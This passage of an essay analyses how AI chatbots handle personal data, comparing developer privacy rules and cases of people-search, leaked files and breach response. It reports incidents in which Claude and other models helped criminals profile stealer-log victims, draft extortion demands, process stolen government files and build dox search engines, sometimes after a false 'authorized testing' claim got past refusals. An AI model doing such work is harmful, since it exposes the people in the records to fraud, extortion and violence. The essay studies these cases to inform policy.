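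Sherman also tested other chatbots by asking, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all refused. Claude mentioned consent, ChatGPT mentioned risk to the person, and Meta AI sent a grimacing emoji and changed the subject. The question named nobody, so there was no address to give, and the refusals show little beyond how each company wants its chatbot to talk about privacy.

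Sherman then asked where else to find someone's home address. Gemini named four people-search sites and explained how to search property tax, voter and court records. ChatGPT described similar sources but named no brokers until Sherman asked for the top ten, and then it listed ten. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's first answer because it leaves a violent person with one more step to take. But that step is small, and withholding the names makes it harder for a woman who wants brokers to delete her listing to find out which ones to write to. It would make more sense for a model to be guarded once a user has named a target, and open when someone asks in general how these sites work.

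Sherman's last criticism is of the companies' lobbying. American AI developers tell courts and lawmakers that they may train models on anything "publicly available", which would include public records. Most of them therefore defend public availability as the test for their own training data, while their chatbots reject that test in conversation. Sherman doubts they will give up their position on training data, because their business depends on it.

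Some developers limit what they collect for training. OpenAI (2025), for example, describes excluding known personal-data aggregators. But a chatbot with web search can still read a data broker's page when a user asks about someone. A developer who wants to keep brokers' listings out of answers would also have to keep them out of the search results the model receives.

### What developers' rules require

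OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has the most detailed rule of those compared here. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". The rule is root-level, so neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

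In OpenAI's examples of the rule, a model asked for the Toronto mayor's phone number should give the office number, and refusing counts as a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal cell phone number, the model should decline and offer the official channels. A user who wants residential real estate agents in Plano, Texas, should get a list with contact details. The model has to gather that list from many pages, which OpenAI accepts because agents advertise to get calls.

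In the last example, a user who says they want a business partnership asks for a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card information. OpenAI wants the model to withhold these details, "even if they've leaked online", and to suggest a better way to approach Acme. It marks a flat refusal as a violation. It does the same for an answer in which the model collects names from LinkedIn, guesses everyone's email address and searches a city property map for their homes.

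The rule rejects the public-availability test for private people. For public figures it keeps a weaker version, under which the model may share information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. OpenAI says that whether information is private "depends in part on context". The mayor's two phone numbers are a good example of contextual integrity, because both requests concern the same person, but one number belongs to the office and the other to the mayor's private life.

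OpenAI departs from contextual integrity by not considering who will receive the data. It allows no "good cause" exception to its limits on private data, so a journalist or a lawyer gets the same answer as a stalker. It does make an exception for reworking material that the user supplies, but this depends on where the data came from rather than on who is asking. Since a chatbot can't check who its users are, this is a reasonable way to stop people from getting private data by lying about who they are. A more serious gap is that the rule is written for requests that seek private data from the start. The four facts about the pharmacy worker are harmless individually, and a model could collect them all before detecting that the combination is private.

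OpenAI published this wording on October 27, 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list later versions of the document from December 18, 2025, which added principles for users under 18, and from August 18, 2026, which dealt with teenagers, false premises and being clear about the model's abilities. Neither note mentions privacy, so the rule is probably still in place, although both versions also made small edits that OpenAI did not list. OpenAI concedes in the October text that its models don't yet fully follow it.

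Anthropic, which makes Claude, has separate documents for users and for the model. Its *Usage Policy* binds Claude's users and the businesses that build on it. According to *Privacy and Identity Rights Prohibition*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic prohibits violating privacy rights under applicable law, "such as sharing personal information without consent", and collecting or soliciting private information without permission, including health data and "non-public contact details".

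Anthropic's privacy clause is mostly a consent test, and the law determines when consent is necessary. The phrase "non-public contact details" still makes public availability relevant, because a user could argue that an address on a people-search site is public. This wording dates from March 2026, and Anthropic has since issued a version dated November 12, 2026. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on privacy law violations* describes recent changes on weapons and on access for verified researchers, but ConductAtlas had not rechecked the privacy clause against the new text.

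*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to reason, and it generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It says Claude should give weight to the interests of people other than the user, but also that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. This approach is closer to contextual integrity than to either simpler test, because it allows the same fact to be fine in one request and wrong in another.

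Askell and colleagues also explain that firm rules work better in some cases, such as when mistakes can cause severe harm or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Requests for a private person's home address fit both, since disclosing it to the wrong person can get someone killed and anyone who wants the address can invent a sympathetic reason. A developer could therefore accept the general argument for judgment and still adopt a fixed rule for home addresses.

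The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy prohibits users from using personal data without legally required consent, and from tracking or monitoring people without their consent. This is a consent test too, though Google can make exceptions, including where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. The ban on tracking would cover the pharmacy worker's timetable even if every fact in it were public.

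xAI's terms of service forbid using Grok for "violating a person's privacy", as Harrison Dupré reported in December 2025. That phrase doesn't embody any of the three tests, because it leaves open what a violation is. xAI had also published a model card, a document describing how a model should behave, which promised filters against harmful requests but did not list requests for personal information among them. A user who asked Grok for a stranger's address may have broken xAI's terms, and Grok answered all the same. Whatever xAI intended, in Futurism's tests Grok behaved as if the public-availability test were its rule.

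### Choosing a response

A model asked to profile someone can refuse, answer in part, point to an official contact channel, or ask what the user wants the information for. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI tells its models never to ask about it as a way of deciding whether to refuse. Asking insults honest users and shows dishonest ones what to say next time. But a model can still ask in order to choose the most useful kind of help. In the example of the mayor's cell phone, the model offers to find the right official channel if the user explains the purpose, but it would not give out the private number whatever the explanation.

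In Sherman's test, by contrast, ChatGPT offered to help determine whether the user's reason for wanting an address was "appropriate and legal", which invites the user to try out different reasons until one is accepted.

It is safer for a model to refuse before it searches than after. Many chatbots show the pages they have consulted, and a refusal still reveals the target's address if it comes with a link to their listing on a people-search site. A model that finds a sensitive detail by accident should leave out both the detail and the link. It also shouldn't say that it has found something it can't share, because that encourages a stalker to keep looking.

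With public figures, a partial answer is usually best. Voters have good reason to want a senator's votes, donors and business interests in one place, and refusing to compile them would protect nobody who needs protection. The model should leave out the senator's home address and children's schools, particularly now that people use such details to plan attacks on officials. Portnoy's fame justifies questions about his company but not about where he lives. Some people are public only under a stage name, like the performer in the February case. A profile of that performer's career would have been fine as long as it did not connect the stage name to the legal one.

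Due diligence means checking someone before relying on them, as an investor does with a company's founder or a tenant with a landlord. Here too the model can limit the profile to what matters to the relationship. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord owns the building, holds any license the city requires and has lost cases against earlier tenants, but the landlord's divorce and holiday photos are irrelevant. The model should also say how sure it is that each record concerns the right person, given how often Grok returned a namesake. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to see and dispute the background reports that companies sell to landlords and employers. Only the user sees a chatbot's profile, so the landlord can't correct a mistake in it.

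An official body can do some checks better than a model can. In England and Wales, a woman who fears that her boyfriend has been violent before can ask the police about him under a scheme known as Clare's Law. The police check who she is and whether she is at risk, and they tell her only what she needs to protect herself. The flow of information is restricted, and the sender can verify the recipient, which a chatbot can't do. The process takes time, so a model can reasonably help her look for news reports or published court judgments about him while she waits.

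Requests about missing relatives are among the hardest to refuse because most of the people who make them are sincere. A man can mean no harm in looking for the sister he last saw 20 years ago, but she may have left to get away from the family, and he and the model may not know that. Some charities that trace relatives find the person first, ask whether they want contact, and pass on an address only if they agree. Consent works well as the transmission principle here because the charity can ask for it. The model can help the man choose a tracing service and write the letter it will forward. It can also search for an obituary, which would end his search and which the family would have published for people to read. If he thinks his sister is in immediate danger, he should call the police.

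Tracing services are slow and sometimes fail, so relying only on them will keep apart some families who would have been glad to meet. This drawback is worth accepting because the sister can still get in touch later if she wants to, but once her brother knows where she lives, she can't undo that.

Abuse victims and abusers may send the model the same message. A woman who has fled her husband may want his current address so that she can avoid the area or have court papers delivered to him. A husband looking for the wife who fled can claim to be a victim too, and he will if the model gives addresses to people who say they are. The model should therefore withhold the address from both and explain the options that would help a real victim. A domestic violence advocate can help her plan, and a court clerk can tell her how to have papers served if she doesn't know where he is. In many US states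 she can also apply for a substitute address that keeps her own out of public records.

A woman may want to know what her husband could find out about her. If a model compiled a profile of her, it could be giving that information to her husband posing as her. It can instead explain how to search for her own name, which people-search sites to check and how to get them to delete her listing. The husband would learn little from those instructions that he couldn't find with a search engine, and the listing may be gone by the time he looks.

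## Requests to summarize or reorganize leaked files the user already has

If a chatbot refuses to look up a pharmacy worker's address for a stranger, the stranger may never find it. But a user who uploads the pharmacy's stolen customer file already has every address in it, so refusing to sort or summarize the file can look pointless. OpenAI largely accepts that argument. Under its Model Spec, models should withhold private details even when they are available online, but a transformation exception allows them to rework restricted content, including private data, that the user has supplied.

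### What the exception allows

OpenAI tells its models to accept "limited requests" to rework or analyze material that the user has put into the conversation. These include translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. The model may use only what the user supplied, so it may not fill in missing parts or fetch restricted content from a link or a title. A user who uploads a stolen file may therefore get help with it, but a user who only pastes a link to the file should not.

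In OpenAI's example of private data, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet with only each graduate's name, class year and phone number. OpenAI says the model should produce the spreadsheet and counts a refusal as a violation. Contextual integrity supports the same response if the user is a graduate planning a reunion, since colleges make such directories so that graduates can reach each other. But a telemarketer who had obtained the directory would get the spreadsheet too, because the model doesn't check who is asking.

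OpenAI reasons that if the user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". It adds that many tools without advanced AI can encode, format, spell-check or translate text, and that people such as content moderators have legitimate reasons to classify sensitive material.

The model should also assume that the user has the right to supply the content, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. OpenAI handles misuse mostly outside the model, by means such as blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity, because a model often lacks the context to judge. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access.

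Assuming that users have permission to share what they upload is sensible for most files. Office workers routinely use staff lists and customer tables, and a model that demanded proof of permission for each one would be useless to them. But a user's agreement to the terms of use is poor evidence that a file wasn't stolen, since a thief has already ignored a more serious prohibition. Sometimes the file shows where it came from, for example through a hacker's note in the first row, or the user mentions the forum where it was posted. A developer could keep the assumption for ordinary files and tell the model to drop it when such signs appear.

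OpenAI tells its models to refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, but the models aren't supposed to probe for one. A model may therefore summarize or reorganize leaked files for a blackmailer who doesn't mention the plan.

This wording dates from October 2025. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a version of the Model Spec organized around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is care, which includes attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the transformation exception has probably survived in some form.

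The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also explicitly calls for "contextual integrity", according to Cornelißen (2026), *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Information that suits a private answer to the user may not belong in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy later asks for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and the message must not mention the pregnancy (Loupia, 2026, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*). The example protects the user's own secret, but if norms still apply to what a user tells the model, it is hard to see why they should not also apply to information about strangers in an uploaded file, who never chose to tell the model anything.

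### Ten million records at ten seconds each

Suppose a breach file holds ten million records and a person needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading the whole file would take about 27,800 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 14 years, and a hundred people would need about seven weeks.

A model can do the same reading cheaply. Assuming each record is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and a small model costs ten cents per million tokens, reading the file would cost $100. Even at 50 times that price, it would cost less than hiring one reader for a year.

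The comparison exaggerates what the model adds to some tasks. Any search tool can find one name among ten million records in seconds. If the file has a column for unpaid debt, a person with basic programming skills can sort by it in minutes. The 27,800 hours are a fair baseline only when no column contains the answer, such as when someone wants to know which customers sound lonely in their messages to a help desk.

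A thief may also need only a few victims. If one record in 1,000 is worth exploiting, a person reading without a model finds ten victims in about 28 hours, which a patient criminal can manage. Finding ten takes about 2,800 hours if only one record in 100,000 is worth exploiting. The model therefore helps most when the user is looking for something rare, such as a judge with a gambling problem.

302.ai left a folder of more than 144,000 chat logs exposed. Reading them at one minute each would take 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year. The amount of reading gave the people in the logs some protection. A model that summarizes each log and ranks the people who wrote them by how embarrassing their secrets are removes that protection, even though the user already had every log.

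OpenAI's argument about other tools mentions encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation, but not summarizing or classifying, which are the permitted tasks that matter most for a large leaked file. The word "limited" in the exception could exclude a job of this size, but OpenAI doesn't define it.

A user could also split the file into thousands of small requests, each of which looks limited. The model can't count requests outside its context, so the developer has to monitor the volume across the whole account. Monitoring also fails if the user asks for a general sorting program and runs it on their own computer. A model can't reasonably refuse to write such a program, though an ordinary program can't judge which people in the file sound lonely.

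### Why having the file does not settle the matter

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec classed both dangerous information and sensitive personal data as restricted content, and the exception let models transform either, according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The argument that the user already has the material is stronger for dangerous information. Someone who gets a German poison recipe translated into English still has only one recipe, whereas a file on ten million people could lead to ten million separate harms. Most of the people in that file are safe only because nobody has looked at their entry yet.

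OpenAI did not allow every request involving material the user already had. The same version prohibited all sexual content involving minors, including transformations of material the user had supplied. The 2025 text also says OpenAI's models should never facilitate mass surveillance, and sorting millions of strangers by their illnesses comes close to that. A developer could therefore add a limit for leaked personal data without giving up the exception.

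The table below applies contextual integrity to six requests. In each case, the user has uploaded the file and the model can identify what kind of file it is.

| Request | Could the user do it without a model? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the user's own record | Usually | Allow |
| Translate a two-page letter sent to the user | Yes, with any translation tool | Allow |
| Turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet | Yes, with some typing | Allow |
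| Find a neighbour in a stolen customer file | Yes, in seconds | Refuse |
| Sort stolen patient records by diagnosis | Yes, with basic programming skills | Refuse |
| Work out from leaked chat logs who is in debt | Only by reading for months | Refuse |

The middle column shows how much a refusal achieves, which is a lot in the last row and very little for the neighbour, but it doesn't determine the answer. Refusing the request about the neighbour is still right under contextual integrity, and honest users lose almost nothing from it.

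The exception works well for a person's own record. Someone whose insurer leaked her file may not understand its billing codes, and explaining them gives her information about herself. The exception also works for most short documents. If a user uploads a leaked two-page city council memo, a summary saves a few minutes and doesn't single anyone out. But even one stolen page of a therapist's notes can ruin a patient's life. A model should decline to summarize such a page for a stranger if it can identify what the page is.

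Translation is usually harmless because free tools already do it, but it can matter more than OpenAI suggests. A thief who can't read Finnish gets little from a Finnish clinic's records until someone translates them. The model should translate the clinic's letter telling a patient about the breach, but not other patients' records.

The exception fails most clearly when a user asks to sort strangers by diagnosis or debt. A clinic keeps diagnoses so that its staff can treat individual patients. A stranger can't use a list of the clinic's HIV patients, sorted by home town, to treat any of them, but an employer could use it to reject applicants, or a criminal to extort money. Similarly, if a debt collector's file is sorted to put elderly people with large debts first, a fraudster who sells fake loans could use it as a call list.

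OpenAI's ban on adding material prevents only part of this. If a pharmacy's file lists medicines, a model that labels each customer with a probable illness adds something that wasn't in the upload, so a strict reading of the ban forbids it. But if the file has a column of diagnoses, sorting by it adds nothing, and the exception allows it. Patients whose diagnoses are written down therefore get less protection than customers whose illnesses the model would have to guess.

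### Breach responders, reporters and researchers

Some people need to process large leaked files quickly. Under the GDPR, a company that loses personal data usually has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. At ten seconds per record, reading ten million records in 72 hours would take nearly 400 people working nonstop. The company can send the regulator details later, but its customers may need to change passwords or cancel cards at once. A model's speed is a good reason to let people responding to a breach use it, even though the same speed makes it dangerous when a stranger has the files.

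Responders don't need to see everything the model reads. The model can list each affected person with the kinds of data exposed, such as "passport number, home address", and leave out the actual numbers and addresses. The company should run the model in a system that only the response team can access, because uploading the file to a public chatbot would give the data to another company. It should also log searches and delete the working copies afterwards.

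Reporters, by contrast, are looking for wrongdoing that the people in the files would rather hide. For the Panama Papers, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists made 2.6 terabytes of documents searchable and gave more than 370 journalists access through a protected website, so they could search for the names of politicians in their own countries without reading millions of emails. In May 2016 the consortium published a database of more than 200,000 offshore companies and trusts with the names of people linked to them, but left out bank accounts, emails, passports and phone numbers.

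A model can help investigate leaked files by searching for named officials, tracing company ownership and marking the pages that support each finding. It should leave out details about officials' children and medical bills unless they are part of the story. Anyone can defensibly ask which ministers own companies that won state contracts, but a request for every client's passport number is indefensible even when it comes from a famous newspaper.

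Academic researchers who use leaked data are often looking for patterns, not information about particular people. Studies of leaked passwords, for example, show which ones people reuse, which helps companies block weak choices. *Ethical Issues in Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reviewed more than 20 peer-reviewed papers that dealt with such data. The papers handled ethics inconsistently and sometimes not at all, and few recorded approval from an ethics board. The problem was poor reasoning as well as too little caution, since Thomas and colleagues found that researchers also often overlooked good justifications for their work.

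*Ethical Requirements for Responsible Research with Hacked Data* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) accepts such research only under certain conditions, including that researchers cannot get equivalent data legitimately, that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and that an ethics committee reviews the project. The condition about equivalent data is especially useful for a model. For example, if a student wants to practice data analysis on stolen hospital records, the model can generate fictional records to use instead.

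The 2015 Ashley Madison leak shows how difficult the remaining cases are. Hackers published customer records from the dating site, which marketed itself to married people seeking affairs. *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched the records to groups that included police officers, financial advisers and company executives. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to have engaged in misconduct.

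The published result names nobody, but to get it the researchers had to link named people to a site for affairs. A model that helped with this step would handle the same list that a blackmailer wants. A university could reduce the danger by doing the matching on a closed system, replacing names with codes and destroying the key. A general-purpose chatbot can't verify that any of this has happened, so it should decline the matching and offer help with the statistics once the names are removed. This will slow down some honest researchers, who can reasonably object that their ethics board has already approved the work. They are better served by a model that their university runs under its own controls.

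### Have I Been Pwned

Breached data can be useful to the people in it without becoming available to everyone else. Security researcher Troy Hunt started Have I Been Pwned in 2013. A visitor enters an email address and learns which known breaches included it and what kinds of data they exposed. The site doesn't show the exposed phone numbers, addresses or messages.

Hunt marks some breaches as sensitive, including the one at Ashley Madison. A public search for an email address doesn't reveal whether it appeared in a sensitive breach. To find out, a person must prove that they control the address by opening a message sent to it. A company can likewise check the addresses on its own domain after proving that it controls the domain. In terms of contextual integrity, Hunt restricts the recipient as well as the information type.

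The site's password checker reveals even less. The visitor's device converts the password into a hash, a string of 40 characters from which the password is hard to recover, and sends only the first five. Those five characters have just over a million possible combinations, so many leaked passwords share each one. The site returns the endings of all the leaked passwords' hashes that start with the same five characters, and the device checks for a match itself, so the site never receives the password or its full hash.

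Anyone can search for a neighbour's email address and see the breaches that Hunt has not marked as sensitive, which may reveal where the neighbour shops or plays games. People can opt out of public searches, but many don't know that the site exists. Hunt accepts this small loss of privacy so that worried people can get an answer without registering.

A chatbot can also name the kinds of data in a leak without repeating the data. It normally can't email users to check who is asking, unless the developer gives it a tool for that. A user who wants to know whether they are in a well-known breach will often do better to check Hunt's site than to upload a stolen file.

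### Answers between helping and refusing

A model that can't verify the user can often give an answer that would be safe for most people who might ask.

The model can describe a file in totals without names, for example that it contains 40,000 driver's licenses or that a third of its records include a diagnosis. Such totals are enough for a news story or a first report to a regulator. But a total of one can identify somebody, like the single Albanian student in the Harvard dataset. Overlapping questions can also reveal information about individuals. If 12 people on a street are in debt and the total drops to 11 when the user leaves out house number 9, someone at number 9 is in debt. The model should give totals only for large groups and decline a series of questions that narrows down to one household.

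The model can remove names and contact details before it summarizes a document. This works for a memo about a company's finances that happens to name a few employees, but it works badly for chat logs because people mention their jobs, towns and illnesses in passing. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested could still identify some scientists from partly redacted interviews. For material like this, the model should summarize themes across many people and leave out individual stories.

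The model can limit its search to the user's own details. The user gives an email address, and the model reports which kinds of data the file holds about that address's owner, such as "your phone number and two orders", without giving the number or the orders themselves. Someone who enters another person's address then learns less than the file would show. For files like Ashley Madison's or Tea's, the model should not even confirm that the person is in them.

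The model can describe a leaked file's fields. For example, it can say that the file has about ten million rows, with columns for name, date of birth, insurer and diagnosis, and that it seems to come from a health insurer. Someone who has accidentally found an exposed folder can use this to work out whom to warn and how urgently, without reading any patient's details. A thief would learn little that the column headings don't already show. The model can then draft a message to the insurer that gives the file's location and includes no sample records.

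## Requests to act on leaked records

An agent with an email account can draft a report about an exposed folder of insurance records and send it to the insurer. It can also email every patient named in the folder and demand money.

Besides contacting people, a model acting on leaked records may locate them, rank them for some kind of treatment, hire or reject them, log in with their passwords, or publish their details. Ranking people differs from reorganizing a file for a user, though both can produce a similar sorted list, because the order determines who gets a phone call or loses a job offer.

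### Wrongs that do not depend on privacy

Many of these acts are wrong wherever the information came from. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. The scammers found their victims through advertisements, not stolen files, and used ChatGPT to write daily reports on them, including estimates of how much to take from each man in a final payment. A model should refuse to write such reports because they help criminals steal from people, a reason that doesn't depend on any theory of privacy. Threatening to publish someone's diagnosis unless they pay is coercion, and logging in with a stranger's password is a crime in most countries even if the intruder only looks around.

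Contextual integrity is more useful when an act is neither fraudulent nor coercive. Suppose an employer's hiring agent sees in the shop's stolen file that an applicant buys a lot of wine, and moves her to the bottom of the list. The employer hasn't lied to her or threatened her, and in many places no employment law forbids judging her by her purchases. This is still wrong under contextual integrity, because she gave the shop that information to get the wine delivered and the employer's agent used it to rank her for a job.

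Under contextual integrity, the people whose records were leaked are also victims, even when the crime is described as extortion of someone else. If a criminal steals a clinic's records and the clinic pays to keep them private, the patients' records have still passed to a criminal, who may keep a copy. Contextual integrity also gives a model grounds to refuse a request before anyone has been threatened. For example, a user might ask for a list of patients ranked by how much they might pay to hide a diagnosis, which no norm of health care allows.

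### Two criminals who used Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to analyze logs from "stealer" malware, which copies data such as browsing records from infected computers. They had Claude sort the websites that victims visited into categories, rank each victim's interests by how often they visited, and build profiles of their behavior. The criminal then showed off the system on a Russian-speaking hacking forum. Anthropic says such profiles help criminals choose which victims to pursue and how to approach them.

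A stealer log is something like a dossier even before a model reads it, because it contains the victim's whole browsing history, which is usually stored only on her own computer. Claude made thousands of lines of the log usable.

The other criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the organizations' files instead of locking them as ransomware does. Claude analyzed the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victims' own figures. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 but occasionally higher.

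Claude also drew up plans to make money from the data in other ways, such as selling it or extorting the people in it. Anthropic wrote a simulated plan to illustrate this, and one option in it is to threaten an organization's largest donors with disclosure of their gifts. The donors would have no say in whether the organization paid, and paying might not protect them.

Anthropic's investigators found the extortion campaign by searching for misuse without waiting for an automatic alert. They banned the accounts, began developing an automated tool to screen for this kind of activity, and gave technical details of the attack to the authorities. By then, the criminal had reached 17 organizations. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorized security testing, which is another reason not to rely on the job a user claims to have.

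### Cases from 2026

A theft from Mexican government agencies involved far more people. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Gambit Security found that an unknown attacker had used Claude to help steal 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes how the attackers then built a program that passed files from 305 servers through an OpenAI model. The program produced 2,597 reports, which the attackers gave back to Claude to learn from. A model that summarizes stolen files can therefore help with the next theft, even if the request mentions only the files.

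Claude refused some of the attackers' requests. OpenAI said its tools had refused attempts to break its rules. That is consistent with the 2,597 reports only if the models refused some requests but still processed the files. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that it had been breached. Gambit announced its findings together with $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to want attention. But both AI companies confirmed banning accounts, so the story is hard to dismiss entirely. In February it was still unclear what the attackers had done with the identities, if anything.

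Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine for tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers and information from justice-system breaches. The hacktivist added files stolen from political organizations and their suppliers, then put the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. One stolen set held about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

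A person listed in a search engine for leaked records could lose a job or be visited by a violent opponent, even if nobody defrauded or blackmailed them. Contextual integrity explains this wrong better than a rule against fraud. Party members give their names to their party and patients give their identifiers to a health service, but the search engine lets anyone with a grudge find both.

Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for threatening to leak data unless it is paid. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. One affiliate was developing a shop for stolen cards with an interactive map of the victims' addresses. Buyers don't need a map of where victims live to use a stolen card number, so the shop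 would expose victims to more than fraud.

In another operation described in the same report, an operator whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped turn the messages into profiles of people who might inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria, noting who was short of money or separated from family. It scored candidates by how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and advised the operator during conversations. The operator also used Claude to locate Uyghur businesses. Claude declined several of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, but it had already done much of the work that would lead to an interrogation.

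Google has described attackers doing similar profiling with public information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says attackers asked models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, which helps them send convincing messages to the right employees. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to profile high-value targets. These attackers didn't need leaked records, although a stolen staff file would also have given them personal phone numbers and home addresses.

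### Why bans and refusals are not enough

Outside researchers at Gambit uncovered the Mexican thefts when they came across the attacker's conversations with Claude while looking for traces that hackers leave online. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts. In the ShinyHunters case, it also contacted victims, authorities and other companies, which can protect people in a way that a ban alone does not.

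Banned users often return. In a separate case involving biology research, Anthropic says a banned operator regained access within days. The French-speaking hacktivist used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Programs use these keys as passwords to reach a model, so the hacktivist's activity seemed to come from the customers.

A ban also doesn't disable a tool that someone has already built. Anthropic acknowledges this about a surveillance platform that a consultant designed with Claude for Mali's intelligence service, because the platform runs on local models. A ban probably wouldn't disable the hacktivist's search engine either, since looking up a name in a finished database doesn't require Claude.

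A refusal comes earlier than a ban, but it may not stop the user. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are not typical misuse. These published cases are good evidence of what criminals do with stolen records, but they can't show what share of all requests to act on such records are hostile.

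### Acts that protect people

Many people who ask a model to act on leaked records want to limit the damage. They may want to warn the people whose data leaked, change passwords or report the leak to whoever held the records.

Even a warning can depart from the norms under which people gave their details. The neighbour gave the shop her email address so that it could tell her about her parcels. A message from the shop about the leak is close to that purpose, but one from a stranger who has the file is not, and it may well frighten her. An evaluator could still approve the stranger's warning because it serves her interests, but it is better for the shop to warn her, since it can check which records are accurate and has staff who can answer her questions.

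A breach warning should state what kinds of data leaked and what the user can do, without repeating the data, since other people may read her email. It also shouldn't contain a login link or ask for personal details, because criminals send fake breach warnings to collect passwords. If the leak came from an app like Tea, an abusive partner could learn from the subject line alone that she used it. The company might do better to show the warning only after she logs in, although some users will then never see it.

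An agent can help a user change her own leaked password and find other accounts where she used it. Changing other people's passwords is harder to defend. Suppose someone finds a list of 5,000 leaked passwords and asks an agent to log in to each account and change the password before a thief does. The motive is good, but the agent would have to break into 5,000 accounts and lock out their owners. The website's operator can cancel the passwords without breaking in, so the agent should help the user report the list to the operator.

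Whoever reports a leak also has to decide when to make it public. Gambit told the press about the Mexican thefts in February 2026 but held back its full technical report until April 10 to give the affected organizations more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Publishing everything in February could have helped other attackers, while saying nothing until April would have left citizens unaware that a stranger might have their tax records. Releasing an outline first and the details later is a reasonable compromise, and an agent that drafts an announcement can suggest it.

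### When most requests are protective

Suppose users upload leaked customer files and ask an agent to help contact the people listed. Of 1,000 such requests, 980 are protective and 20 are hostile, and the agent can't tell them apart. If the agent helps fully, each protective request does 1 unit of good and each hostile one does 100 units of harm. These numbers are invented, but the gap between 1 and 100 is plausible, because a warning might save someone an hour of trouble while an extortionist can take a victim's savings.

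Full help does 980 units of good and 2,000 units of harm, for a net harm of 1,020. Refusing everyone does neither good nor harm, so it is better than full help even though 98% of the users mean well. For the good from full help to equal the harm, there would have to be 100 protective requests for every hostile one, and here there are 49.

The developer could also limit the agent to notification. The agent would send a fixed warning to the addresses in the file, or tell the company that held the data, and give the user no records. Suppose this keeps 80% of the good and reduces the harm to 5 units per hostile request. Some good is lost because some well-meaning users needed more help, and some harm remains because a malicious user could still frighten people with needless warnings.

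| Policy | Good from 980 protective requests | Harm from 20 hostile requests | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 980 | 2,000 | −1,020 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send a fixed warning | 784 | 100 | +684 |
| Send a warning that the user writes | 784 | 1,200 | −416 |

The last row assumes that a hostile user who can write the message does 60 units of harm with it, for example by adding a link to a fake login page. Notification passes only if the agent controls the text and the recipients closely enough to keep the harm below about 39 units per hostile request (784 divided by 20).

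Hostile users could do much of this harm without the agent. If the agent adds only 30 of the 100 units of harm, full help does 980 units of good and 600 of harm, a net gain of 380. But well-meaning users can also send emails themselves. If the agent adds only 30% of the good as well, full help does 294 units of good and 600 of harm, so it is again a net loss.

The result also depends on how many requests are hostile. With five in 1,000, full help comes out 495 ahead and the fixed warning 771 ahead. Full help beats the fixed warning only if no more than two requests in 1,000 are hostile. Real figures for leaked records are hard to find. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT helps identify more scams than it helps carry out. That makes it plausible that most requests are protective, but OpenAI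 has an interest in saying so, and a bare majority would be far from enough to justify full help in this example.

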